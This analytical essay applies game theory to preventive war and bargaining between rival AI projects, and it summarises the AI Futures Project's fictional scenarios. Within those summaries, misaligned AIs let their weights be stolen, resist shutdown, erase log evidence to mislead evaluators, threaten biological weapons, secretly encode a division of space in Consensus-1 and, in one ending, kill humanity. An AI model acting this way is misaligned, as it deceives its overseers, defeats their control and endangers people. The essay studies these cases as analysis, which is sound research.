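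The rule covers only the next moment, so it can give the wrong answer if the value of striking is about to jump. Under the rule, a leader should attack if its strike is worth 0.70 today, it expects no improvement tomorrow and the daily risk of closure is 10%. But if it expects a breakthrough in three days that would raise the value to 0.95, waiting for the breakthrough is worth about 0.83.

### Reasons to wait

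The value of a strike can rise as the capability gap widens, and also because later attacks may be less destructive. On 15 March, the leader might have to bomb data centres, but a week later it might be able to disable them remotely without killing anyone. If this cut the cost of attacking from 0.20 to 0.05, it would add about 0.02 a day to S, as much as the widening gap adds on 15 March. A leader that is far enough ahead might never need to start an open war. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes how such a leader could interfere with its adversaries' AI development while building up its economy, industry and military.

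Waiting also gives the leader time to find out how strong its rival is. Suppose the leader sees a 30% chance that the rival already has a hidden defence. Striking is worth 0.85 if there is no defence and 0.10 if there is one, so on average it is worth about 0.63. If the leader could find out in two days, it would strike only if there was no defence and otherwise hold off, which is worth 0.50. Even with a 2% daily risk that the window closes, waiting to find out is worth about 0.74. Because a strike cannot be undone, a leader that can soon resolve its doubts has a strong reason to wait.

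The leader may want to use some of its lead for safety work too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states racing toward superintelligence, points out that a frontrunner may pause while it is ahead, whereas the side that is behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes that research time makes a system more likely to be safe, quickly at first and then more slowly. If each day of research removed about 5% of the remaining risk, a system that was initially certain to be dangerous would have a roughly 65% chance of being safe after 21 days. A leader that began a war on 15 March would probably have less time for this work.

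Finally, the leader may get more from a settlement than from a strike. In the March example, no strike is worth more than 0.86, so the leader should prefer any lasting deal that gives it 0.90. On 21 March, the rival has about a 4% chance of winning and a war would reduce its payoff by 0.10, so it would gladly accept the remaining 0.10. A higher v also makes waiting safer, because the leader loses less if the window closes.

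### Reasons to strike

A leader that sees its ceiling approaching can expect S′ to fall to zero and then turn negative. Even if the rival is still behind, the leader feels pressure to act once the rival is close to acquiring a defence or a way to retaliate, since either would raise h.

The leader's incentive to strike also depends on what it fears will happen after the window closes. If it thinks the rival will build an unsafe AI, v might be 0.30 instead of 0.50. The daily risk of closure needed to justify an immediate strike on 20 March would then fall from about 11% to 7%. Tan describes a similar effect in the decision to deploy AGI, where developers who believe their safety work is better than their rival's have an additional reason to deploy first. That reason grows with the size of the catastrophe they fear.

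Tan's main result is that the danger of a shared catastrophe may not slow a race at all. Suppose that deploying an AI costs 1, that it has an even chance of being safe, and that every side would lose 10 if it were unsafe. A developer with no competitors should deploy only if the prize is worth more than 12. But if a rival will deploy the same system whenever the developer holds back, the developer faces the same risk of catastrophe either way, so it deploys as soon as the prize is worth more than 2. Giving the loser 40% of the prize would raise that threshold to 10.

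This argument fits two projects that are level better than two that are three weeks apart. A leader whose rival can't deploy until 22 March can wait beyond today and still deploy first. As its lead runs out, its position becomes more like the one Tan describes. Tan contrasts the race with a nuclear standoff, in which waiting means survival and more destructive retaliation makes a first strike less attractive. A leader deciding whether to attack a nuclear-armed rival is in the standoff rather than the race.

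### When the rival has to promise

In the strike condition from Fearon's model, the rival cannot rely on the leader's promises about the future because the leader's power is rising. Once the leader reaches its plateau, it is the leader that cannot rely on the rival's promises. The table shows the March example with the same assumptions about winning and a war cost of 0.10 for each side. It omits the rival's defence, which would end the leader's advantage sooner.

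| Date | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's war value | Rival's war value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 67% | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| 15 March | 80% | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 21 March | 96% | 0.86 | −0.06 |
| 1 April | 92% | 0.82 | −0.02 |
| 8 April | 80% | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 11 April | 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

On 1 March the rival needs the leader to promise that it will still share power three weeks later, but on 21 March the leader needs the rival to promise that it will not use its recovery to demand more. The rival may sincerely accept a share of 0.10 that day, but by 11 April it could get 0.40 by fighting. The leader would then concede at least that much to avoid a war, so it would keep at most 0.60. The three weeks of near-complete control before then would add almost nothing. Striking on 21 March is worth 0.86 to the leader, so it will prefer to strike unless something can hold the rival to its promise.

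Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not expect this reversal. They argue that if capability grows at least linearly, the leader's chance of winning will stay the same or rise, so any concessions it extracts only make a later attack more attractive. But their argument depends on how capability affects a war. Linear growth keeps the leader's odds constant if the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' capabilities, but lowers them if it depends on the ratio, as in the March example. A leader that started 21 days earlier would be twice as capable as its rival on day 42, with a 67% chance of winning, but only 11% more capable on day 210, with a 53% chance.

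A deal might be easier to enforce at the plateau than at the start. In early March, the rival needs a promise from the leader but is getting weaker and has little means of enforcing one. In late March, the leader is at its strongest and can insist on inspectors or a cap on the rival's computers before agreeing to a deal. The rival has reason to accept, because the alternative is a war it would almost certainly lose. The cap would still have to hold after 11 April, when the leader might have to enforce it against an equal. A leader that wanted peace might therefore offer a much larger share than the rival's weakness required, so that the rival would have less to gain from breaking the deal later.

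### The rival looks ahead

In the polarity model, the side that is behind rarely attacks. Even when Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let it choose, its attack succeeds only if L + a < d. With the 21-day numbers, L + a is 35 and d is 10, so the attack would fail. The leader would also probably attack first. But these results assume that neither side can prepare an attack until it has completed its takeoff. A real rival could have bombers, hackers and saboteurs long before it had a superintelligence.

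A rival that understands the leader's window has a reason to strike early. Suppose the rival expects an equal split if it gets through March without an attack, and that any attack will come on 21 March, when the leader is strongest. The next table shows how likely the rival must think this attack is before it would rather strike first. On 8 February, three weeks before the leader reaches superintelligence, the rival's chance of winning is 40%.

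| Date of the rival's decision | Rival's war value | Chance of a leader's strike that makes attacking better |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | 0.30 | 36% |
| 1 March | 0.23 | 48% |
| 15 March | 0.10 | 72% |

The rival's temptation to attack is strongest before the leader has any attack ready. If it thinks there is an even chance that the leader will strike, it should attack on 1 March or sooner. By 15 March, it would do better to put its efforts into defence. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney also thinks there is a significant risk of war before superintelligence arrives, partly because of commitment problems. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that a side that reaches superintelligence unharmed could prevent the other from attacking, which would make the rival's last chance to attack earlier still.

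Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the leader has little reason to defend itself, because in their model a failed attack leaves it about as well off as a successful defence. But the leader cannot attack until 15 March and is exposed in the meantime. If it spent 10 days on defence before preparing an attack, it would be ready to attack on 25 March, and its window would last 7 days instead of 17. Defending first makes the leader safer and gives the rival less to fear. A leader that prepares both at once, or skips the defence, keeps the longer window but gives the rival more reason to attack early.

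*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds a similar pattern between an AI and the humans who might shut it down. The game has a peaceful equilibrium and one in which both sides attack, and expecting an attack makes the AI more willing to attack. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic about the United States and China. In his basic game, cooperation would bring both countries the most growth, but each has a reason to sabotage the other whatever the other does. Adding pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable.

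This reasoning applies even if the window is not real. The RAND collection's editors stress Mueller's argument that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, so a rival might attack to prevent a disarming strike that was never technically possible. Proof that the rival's defence worked would calm the rival and end the leader's temptation to strike, but it is hard to provide safely. If the rival lets the leader watch the defence being built, the leader can see when its window will close and may strike just before. If the rival hides the defence, the leader has to guess, which makes a strike riskier but does not convince the leader that it has time to wait.

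## A bargain between rival AIs in the AI Futures scenario

The AIs in the polarity model cannot make deals, so each can only attack, defend or wait. The fullest account of superhuman AIs settling their differences is AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which three AIs come close to war in late 2027 and then divide the universe between them. It adapts the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, with two main changes. Several American companies are almost level, and an AI resists when it expects its developers to shut it down. Both scenarios are fictional, though the group tried to make each step plausible.

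### A lead of one month

As the story opens in early 2027, the American company OpenBrain is a month ahead of two domestic competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. China's leading company, DeepCent, is more than six months behind. Chinese hackers narrow this gap by stealing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) of an OpenBrain model, and DeepCent builds its own AI, Deep-1, from them.

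In September OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, becomes better than any human at AI research. It is also misaligned, meaning its goals conflict with the ones its developers intended, and it expects them to find out. So it lets the next Chinese theft succeed. At DeepCent it gains computers and a possible ally in Deep-1, which is also misaligned. In late October the American government orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. Because of the two thefts and the shutdown, China, which had been more than six months behind, has the more capable AI by early November.

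Agent-4 and Deep-1 have no reason to trust each other. The scenario's main author observes that each would do best by cooperating until it could seize power alone, then betraying the other. The two AIs respond by merging into one organisation, made up of hundreds of thousands of copies of both and spread throughout DeepCent's work. If either betrayed the other, it would be powerless on its own against the United States, which has far more computing power.

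An alliance like this doesn't need a promise, but it lasts only as long as both sides need it. The story is less convincing about why this one lasts. DeepCent soon freezes its copies of Agent-4, and by then Deep-1, renamed Deep-2, is nearly as capable. Deep-2 then has much less to gain from Agent-4, yet the two remain allies. Agent-4's remaining value is that it has copied itself to computers in other countries, where it can win over governments that Deep-2 does not influence.

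The companies in the story combine more easily than the AIs. NeuroMorph and Elaris merge to catch up with OpenBrain, and NeuroMorph's shareholders receive 40% of the new company. In November the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to transfer most of OpenBrain's computers to Elaris. The one-month lead never causes a strike between these companies, which all answer to one government. A court could protect the 40% if Elaris later tried to take it back, but the AIs have no such authority to enforce a bargain.

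### Three-quarters of space for a 10% chance

On 5 November Agent-4 publishes its own weights and offers its services to dozens of governments. More than a dozen start using it, and many eventually let it control drone and missile targeting. Deep-2 gains control of much of China's military technology. Together the two AIs estimate a 10% chance of taking over the world, and much of that chance depends on turning humans against each other.

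Agent-4 and Deep-2 could wait and gather more resources, but the United States is using its much larger supply of computers to improve Elara-3, the Elaris model, which would soon overtake them. They are therefore the declining side even while they are ahead. In Fearon's model, a side in this position attacks unless it can get a share it believes will last, because a 10% chance of winning now is better than nothing later.

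Agent-4 and Deep-2 first try to push the crisis into a wider war. On 4 December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but does not escalate further. The two AIs conclude that they probably cannot push the conflict far enough, and contact Elara-3. In the story Elara-3 is aligned, so it bargains on behalf of the United States.

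Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell Elara-3 that they have conventional and biological weapons and are willing to use them. They care little about Earth and offer to leave it alone in return for a share of everything else. The three AIs agree that Deep-2 will get 50% of space, Agent-4 25%, and Elara-3 25%, which it will manage for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets more than Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government.

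The AI Futures Project admits that the other AI's three-quarters share is more than the two AIs' relative strength would justify. It says Elara-3 accepts this because it wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and is as cautious about risk as the people it represents. These motives have to be very strong. If a war would give Elara-3's side a 90% chance of controlling everything, and Elara-3 cared only about its average share, it would accept a quarter only if its losses from the war equaled at least 65% of the stakes. If the war itself caused it no losses, it would have to value a quarter of space at least nine-tenths as much as the whole.

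People might be risk-averse here, because a quarter of space is far more than they could use for a very long time. In the story, Agent-4 and Deep-2 are closer to risk-neutral. They expect to become irrelevant without a deal, and they value control of whole galaxies enough to risk destruction. So the outcome depends on each side's attitude to risk as well as its chance of winning, and the side with less to lose does better.

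### Consensus-1

A division of space is worth little to Agent-4 and Deep-2 if Elara-3 can cancel it after becoming superintelligent. Elara-3 also worries that the other two might develop a decisive weapon. Elaris trained Elara-3's predecessor to be honest, but the other AIs don't rely on Elara-3's word. Instead, the three design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce an arms control treaty between governments and, secretly, the division of space. The main author compares Consensus-1 to a government that people obey so that their neighbours cannot rob them.

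Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and these must be new chips that can run nothing else. The AIs estimate that making enough of them will take nearly a year. For the first few months, the parties shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining processors, so that nobody can train a new model. Intelligence agencies search for undeclared computers and hope to keep them below 5% of the total. The United States also uses mass surveillance to check that Agent-4 is not adding to its biological weapons.

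The shutdown throws the economy into disarray, and some people discuss abandoning the treaty. In spring 2028 the first new chips start running Consensus-1. By the end of the year it runs on most AI chips, and a speed limit replaces the ban on AI progress. Until then, the bargain depends largely on mutual fear, and Agent-4 and Deep-2 keep their takeover plan ready in case the treaty collapses. Even afterwards, the AIs are not entirely sure that they have built the division of space into Consensus-1's goals.

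The White House knows about the division of space and accepts it. Agent-4 and Deep-2 disclose only the treaty to the governments that trust them. In later decades Elara-3 helps overthrow the Chinese government, which learns too late that its own AI has betrayed it. Consensus-1 protects the three AIs that designed it, but a government that only signed the treaty cannot know what else Consensus-1 enforces.

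### The two endings of *AI 2027*

Consensus-1 appears in the race ending, one of two endings to *AI 2027*. In this ending, the American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned. In 2028 each persuades its own government to build robots, drones and missiles against the other. In 2029 the two sides agree to replace both AIs with a single successor, Consensus-1. It inherits the goals of the two AIs that designed it, though the public believes it will want both countries to flourish. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because humans are in the way of its factories.

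In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain uses its lead to make its AI safer. By December 2027 the American and Chinese AIs are about equally capable, but the American project has five times as much computing power. China expects to fall permanently behind, so it wants both sides to slow down and considers war if it cannot get a deal. This is the strike problem from Fearon's model, and human diplomats fail to solve it. Neither government wants to be seen to give in, and neither is convinced that inspections could guarantee the other's honesty, so they do nothing.

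The AIs reach an agreement seven months later. The Chinese AI, which is misaligned, secretly offers to betray its government. The American AI, which is aligned and on the stronger side, gets most of the resources in space. The two then design Consensus-1 and a public treaty to disguise its second purpose. America and China start replacing their chips in August 2028, at the same pace so that neither gains an advantage by stopping halfway. In 2030 the Chinese AI helps a coup against the Chinese government.

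### How far to trust the story

The AI Futures Project published its own doubts along with the 2026 scenario. Kokotajlo, who helped shape it, thinks that so much upheaval followed by a grand treaty is a little too fast and too optimistic, though he takes it seriously because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises. He thinks the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or there might have been a third world war. The main author thinks the deal could plausibly collapse, and he wrote the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to work out. He is also more optimistic than the rest of the group about aligning AI.

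All three endings rely on Consensus-1, but they are not three independent pieces of evidence for it, because the 2026 scenario borrowed the idea. Its main author first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which it protected the interests of many countries, but both ran into problems. He does not know whether this reflects a lack of imagination or something about the world. Kokotajlo and colleagues call much of *AI 2027* guesswork, and compare predicting a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

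The scenarios are therefore most useful as a list of devices to examine. Each device must let both sides check the right things, even if one is much less capable, and must be ready before the balance of power shifts.

### Building a joint successor

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, proposed the idea behind Consensus-1. He compared cooperation between two AIs to cooperation between two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts. Merging avoids some of this, but the merged company must keep watching managers who may not act in the owners' interests. Two AIs could build a third that pursued a weighted average of their goals, then hand over everything they owned to it. They would need to check the new AI only once, while it was being built. Dai thought this would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI was running, and that AIs might therefore merge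 until only one was left.

A merger would solve the commitment problem because there would no longer be a separate leader who could cut the rival's share next month. Dai also considered minds that could not merge but could rewrite their own goals, perhaps with a trusted third party confirming that each had done so. He noted that the process might stop when only two groups were left, since nobody would remain to be the third party. A race between two projects starts with only two groups, so it might face this problem from the outset.

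A weighted average of goals might not produce the split the two sides intended. Suppose the leader and the rival agree on weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and each wants as many resources as possible. The successor would give everything to the leader, because each unit counts for 0.6 in the leader's hands and 0.4 in the rival's. The weights would produce a 60–40 split only in special cases, such as if each side valued every doubling of its resources equally. Fixed shares, which Consensus-1 enforces in the 2026 scenario, avoid this problem.

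Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, noticed that two AIs that are rational by the standards of ordinary decision theory may be unable to agree on a successor that is rational in the same sense. For example, if the prize is indivisible and the leader would win a war 60% of the time, both sides might accept a successor that draws lots at those odds. But a successor that maximises the weighted total of the two sides' utilities would give the prize to the leader without drawing lots, because that scores higher. The two sides would have to build an AI that kept to the agreement even when its own calculation favoured something else.

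Differences in belief could also change the shares. Andrew Critch showed in *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that when two parties hold different beliefs, the best machine they can build together gradually gives more priority to whichever party predicts events better. If the leader had given an event an 80% chance, the rival had given it 40%, and it happened, the leader's weight would double relative to the rival's. A leader three weeks ahead would probably make better predictions, so its share could grow without either side breaking the deal.

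Checking a successor is hard if the other side's AI is smarter. In the 2026 scenario, the American government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other for a week, with access to each other's logs and memories. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4, which is more capable, has already removed the clearest evidence from its logs and draws attention to Elara-3's most suspicious behaviour, so human scientists find the results ambiguous. The government shuts Agent-4 down because it is probably misaligned, but never gets proof.

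A new AI that both sides built in the open would have no history to tamper with, which supports Dai's view. But the rival would still have to understand the design. In the March example, the leader is twice as capable as the rival on 1 March and 22 times as capable on 21 March, so the rival is much more likely to miss a hidden flaw if it waits.

The two sides would also need to know how to give a superintelligence the goals they agreed on. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider this impossible today, but easy once researchers can reliably align superintelligence. Two projects racing weeks apart might not be able to do that yet, and a successor they built too early might not obey either of them.

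The two sides could still fight during the handover. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider what happens if one side breaks the deal when the replacement is 30% complete. That side would have to fight all of its opponent's computers, plus the 30% of its own that already run the successor. The next table gives hypothetical numbers, assuming that a side's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined capability and that the successor uses its computers as effectively as the old AI did.

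| Handover complete | Chance of winning for a side that breaks the deal, if equal | If 4 times as capable | If 22 times as capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 80% | 96% |
| 10% | 45% | 72% | 86% |
| 30% | 35% | 56% | 67% |
| 50% | 25% | 40% | 48% |

Suppose the leader is 22 times as capable as its rival, the deal gives it a share of 0.60, and a war would reduce its payoff by 0.10. When the handover is 10% complete, the leader would break the deal, because doing so is worth 0.76 to it, more than its 0.60 share. At 30%, breaking the deal is worth only 0.57, so the leader would stick to it.

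The difficulty is reaching 30% in time. If chips arrived at a steady rate over a year, reaching 30% would take about 110 days. In the ten-day example, the handover would be less than 3% complete when the shift in power ended. Replacing the most important chips first would help, and Kokotajlo and colleagues have both sides do this. But a successor could bind the leader only if something else kept the balance of power from shifting while the two sides installed it.

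### Reading each other's code

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a way for rivals to cooperate without a successor or an enforcer. Two players submit computer programs that choose their moves for them, and each program can read the other's code before it acts.

The two sides in the $100 example can each hold back or strike. War costs each side $20, and we assume a surprise attack wins 80% of the time. The table lists the leader's payoff first.

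| | Rival holds back | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back | $50, $50 | $0, $60 |
| Leader strikes | $60, $0 | $30, $30 |

Striking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both strike and get $30. If each side instead submits a program that strikes unless the other program is identical, the programs match, so both sides hold back and get $50. If the leader submitted a different program, the rival's would strike, and the leader would get at most $30. Neither side can gain by changing its program.

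A test for identical text is fragile, because one extra space would make it fail and start a war. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them. A theorem in logic ensures that two such programs cooperate even if their texts differ.

Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) uses simulation instead. Each program usually simulates the other and copies its choice. A small fraction of the time, it cooperates without running the simulation, which keeps the two programs from simulating each other forever. If that fraction is 5%, a side that always strikes gets an average of $31.50 in the example, still much less than $50.

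Current AI can already write programs of this kind. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models played games by submitting code that their opponents could read, and both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerged. But the players were inspecting short programs, not the models that wrote them. A modern AI is a huge set of numbers produced by training, and nobody can yet work out its future behaviour from them.

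A rival that had read the leader's program would also need to know that the leader was running it, that it controlled everything that mattered, including the leader's weapons, and that nobody could replace it a week later. In a fast takeoff, the leader's AI would improve every day, so the agreement would have to bind each new version or the leader would have to stop improving the AI.

Disclosing an AI's weights could itself shift the balance of power. Hackers steal weights in the scenario, and showing the weights to the rival could help it as much as a theft would. The leader might agree to an inspection in a sealed facility that both sides controlled, but they would first have to build the facility and trust it.

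Both sides could instead place a program between each AI and its weapons that is simple enough for the weaker side to read. Installing it might take days rather than months. But the weaker side would have to be sure that the leader's AI had no other way to attack. A superintelligence that could break into computers over an ordinary network could bypass the program.

### Controlling the hardware

Shared control of computers requires less understanding from the weaker side. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider several ways to verify an agreement, and the most reliable is to switch the chips off. An inspector can confirm that a data centre has no power, or that its cables are cut, without knowing anything about the AI that ran there. A rival 22 times less capable could still do this.

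The disadvantage is the cost, so both scenarios move on to more refined controls. One possibility is to enclose each chip in a tamper-resistant box with a device that checks what the chip is doing. Both sides would help design the devices, supervise their installation and send regular inspectors. This brings back some of the difficulty of checking a smarter opponent, because a much more capable leader might hide a weakness in a device it helped design. Kokotajlo and colleagues also suggest using AI to build a reliable lie detector and asking officials whether they are cheating, though they doubt that politicians would agree.

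Inspections can't cover computers that inspectors don't know about. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that a hidden cluster with 5% of the original computing power would do research at roughly 5% of the original speed. This would hardly matter over a few weeks, but over the year needed to make Consensus-1's chips, it would add up to about 18 days of research at full speed. If only one side cheated, it could gain nearly as much as the 21-day lead that caused the problem. In their scenario, the danger falls once the large monitored data centres are running again, because a small secret one can't compete with them.

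Even a crude shutdown takes time to arrange. In the 2026 scenario, the data centres shut down four weeks after the drone strike, even though AIs do most of the negotiating. A 21-day lead would be over by then. The main author says the controls work only because people had invested in them beforehand. If two projects had inspectors, lists of each other's data centres and an agreed procedure in place before March, they might manage a shutdown within days. Without these, the leader's strike window could open before the shutdown.

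A shutdown would also leave existing AIs intact. With 10% of its computers still running, the leader could keep using the system it already had, including for cyberattacks. The deal would stop the leader from pulling further ahead, but the rival would still be vulnerable to its existing lead. The rival would also have to watch for a restart, since the side that could reconnect its data centres faster would have an advantage if the deal broke down.

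### The race to commit

A device that binds both sides to a deal does not guarantee a fair one. Tennenholtz proved that programs that read each other's code can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself. In the $100 example, where war is worth $30 to each side, a program that demands $69 and fights if it gets less can be as stable as one that demands $50, because the rival does better by accepting $31 than by fighting.

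Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that the power to bind oneself could be dangerous among agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences and ignore how a situation arose. Such agents threaten others they expect to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed toward each other, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other now has to swerve. Each agent therefore wants to commit first, but if both drivers throw out their steering wheels at once, they crash.

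The risk of war depends on how much each side demands. Suppose that each side in the $100 example can secretly bind itself to demand $69 or fight. If neither does, they split the money evenly. If one does, the other accepts $31. If both do, they go to war. When neither side has an advantage, each binds itself 95% of the time in the symmetric equilibrium, so war follows in about 90% of cases. Holding back hardly helps, because accepting $31 is worth only a dollar more than fighting. If the demand were $60 instead, each side would bind itself half the time, and the chance of war would fall to 25%.

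Two AIs could end up at war even if both try to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines that each decides to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. If the leader can use all of the resources and the rival has no use for more than half, the Nash solution gives each of them half, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the leader two-thirds and the rival one-third. If the rival then insists on half and the leader on two-thirds, each will regard the other as a bully and punish it.

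Kokotajlo points out that committing first by the clock does not decide a race like this, because a commitment influences the other side only if that side learns of it before making its own. A leader with a superintelligence on 1 March is therefore not certain to win, even though it can make its commitments three weeks earlier. A rival whose AI came online on 22 March and immediately learned of the leader's demands might give in to them, but not if it had already bound itself to retaliate without looking at them. This gives a trailing project a reason to make drastic commitments before its AI is wise enough to choose them well.

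One objection is that a superintelligence would see the disaster coming and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early works against the wish to think longer, so an AI may commit before it is wise enough. Another objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats. He answers that an AI could make such a threat credible by changing its own code, and that some AIs would be harder to retaliate against than people are. An AI might also give in more readily than a person, because it may not believe other powerful agents will bully it once it has shown weakness. He also notes that brutal threats and costly fights are more common among humans where there is no law. He says he isn't certain the problem is large.

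Neither scenario depicts a commitment race. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, something like a game-theoretic calculation determines the shares, and both AIs accept the result. The 2026 scenario comes closer, since Agent-4 and Deep-2 obtain three-quarters of space partly by threatening a war they would probably lose. If Elara-3 had bound itself beforehand to refuse any demand beyond what its opponents' strength justified, Agent-4 and Deep-2 might have settled for much less, but there would have been a war if they had already bound themselves to insist on three-quarters.

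Later writers disagree about how serious the problem is. A 2025 reply to Kokotajlo is titled *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published an agenda for work on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way AIs bargain that leave every side at least as well off, whatever they would otherwise have done. For example, two AIs could agree that if their demands ever conflict, they will simulate the war and accept the result, so that each keeps its threat but no data centres are bombed.

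The loser would be tempted to break an agreement to accept a simulated defeat, so both sides would need one of the devices above to enforce it. They would also have to agree before either made a harsh commitment, and a rival three weeks behind might not yet have an AI that could take part.

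## A leading state's promise not to use its advantage: "Demonstrating Restraint"

A rival without a superintelligence cannot have one negotiate for it, so if the two projects belong to states, the rival's government has to decide whether to trust the leader's government. In "Demonstrating Restraint", Patell and Guest, of the research groups GovAI and IAPS, ask how the United States could make its promises believable if it were the leader. They worry that other countries might start a war because they feared American AI, even if the fear was exaggerated. They examine a strategy of restraint, in which the United States would keep its lead without "trampling" its adversaries, meaning using the lead to threaten their survival.

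Restraint may give the rival less than a fair share of the wealth that superintelligence creates. The rival could keep its government and borders and still receive almost none of that wealth. In the ten-day example, it would accept this only if it valued bare survival at 0.25 or more, the payoff it expects from a war.

Patell and Guest argue that restraint is in the United States' own interest because a preventive war would harm it greatly even if it won. They note that during the Cold War it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory. They focus on the government, although companies build the AI, partly because foreign governments may not see much difference between the two. For example, when Google's DeepMind built AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go better than any human, Chinese military researchers linked its abilities to American state power.

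### Why the promise may not last

The first obstacle Patell and Guest describe is the power shift problem, in which the gain from breaking the promise may outgrow any penalty the two sides agree on today. Suppose the United States agreed to forfeit $1 trillion, about 3% of its current annual output, if it broke its word. If AI made its economy ten times larger, the same penalty would be 0.3% of annual output. Other countries' disapproval would also matter less to a state that no longer needed their trade or help.

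The other obstacle, the type shift problem, is that the promiser's aims may change. A state's "type" is how much it would want to dominate its rivals if it could. Standard signalling models treat type as fixed, but governments change, and so do the people in them. In Fearon's account, the leader's aims stay the same and it breaks its promise because its power has grown. Patell and Guest add that a leader who sincerely prefers to share today may not next month.

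The leading state's aims can change even in a race of weeks, which leaves little time for an election. Officials who never expected to be able to dominate the world might think about it differently once they could. Patell and Guest think adversaries may assume the worst, because nobody has experience of that much power.

### Four kinds of costly signal

A costly signal backs a promise with a cost, either to show what a state wants or to change what it will later want to do. Patell and Guest use four kinds of costly signal from the political scientist Kai Quek.

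| Kind of cost | When the United States pays | Can it avoid the cost by keeping its promise? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | Losing its reputation after breaking a public pledge |
| Sunk | Now | No | Paying to mobilise troops |
| Installment | Later | No | Maintaining a military base abroad |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, because it gets the payment back | Handing over assets that it forfeits if it breaks its word |

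The appendix to "Demonstrating Restraint" models each kind as a short game. In the tying-hands game, the United States is either restrained and gains nothing from trampling its rival, or aggressive and gains V_D, and the rival does not know which. The United States makes a pledge and will lose m if it breaks it. The rival then either attacks, in which case each side loses c, or waits. If it waits, the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to break the pledge. If the United States breaks it, the rival loses V_B, which is more than c. If the United States keeps it, both sides get their peacetime shares, which the model counts as zero.

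Suppose the United States is the leader in the ten-day example and promises a lasting split of 0.65 to 0.35, matching today's odds of winning a war. A war would do 0.10 of damage to each side, so c is 0.10. On day ten the United States could take the rival's 0.35, so V_D and V_B are both 0.35. An aggressive government will keep its promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain, so the penalty would have to be at least 0.35, more than a third of everything at stake.

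If the penalty is that large, both kinds of government keep the promise, and the rival can wait without knowing which kind it faces. The rival learns nothing from the pledge itself, because an aggressive government would make the same pledge to avoid an attack. But if an aggressive government feared leaving its advantage unused more than it feared a war today, a heavy enough penalty could make it refuse the pledge, and the refusal would reveal that it was aggressive.

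Sunk costs work even less well. A restrained government in the example would accept a sunk cost of up to 0.10 to avoid being attacked, since that is what it would lose in a war. An aggressive one would accept up to 0.45, because it would avoid the war and gain another 0.35 from dominance. An aggressive government would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would. Once sunk, the cost has no effect on the decision to trample. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the United States would owe them whether or not it kept its promise.

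Tying hands and reducible costs can work in principle, but the usual penalties for breaking a promise are too small. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking his word to a foreign adversary if the country benefited. Other states normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate next time, but a dominant power might not care. The United States would also have to rule as a tyrant when it could have prospered as an admired country, though Patell and Guest think this loss is probably not enough to make it keep its promise. Reducible costs don't need an audience to punish the United States, because it loses real assets, but those assets still have to be worth as much as dominance.

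In the appendix's model, if a restrained government has a chance p of turning aggressive before it gains its advantage, the rival should attack when p exceeds c/V_B, which is about 29% in the example. This applies only if the penalty is too small to stop an aggressive government. With a penalty of 0.35 or more, the United States would keep its word even if its aims changed, unless it also came to value dominance more. Patell and Guest overlook this when they say that a changing type can undermine the tying-hands solution.

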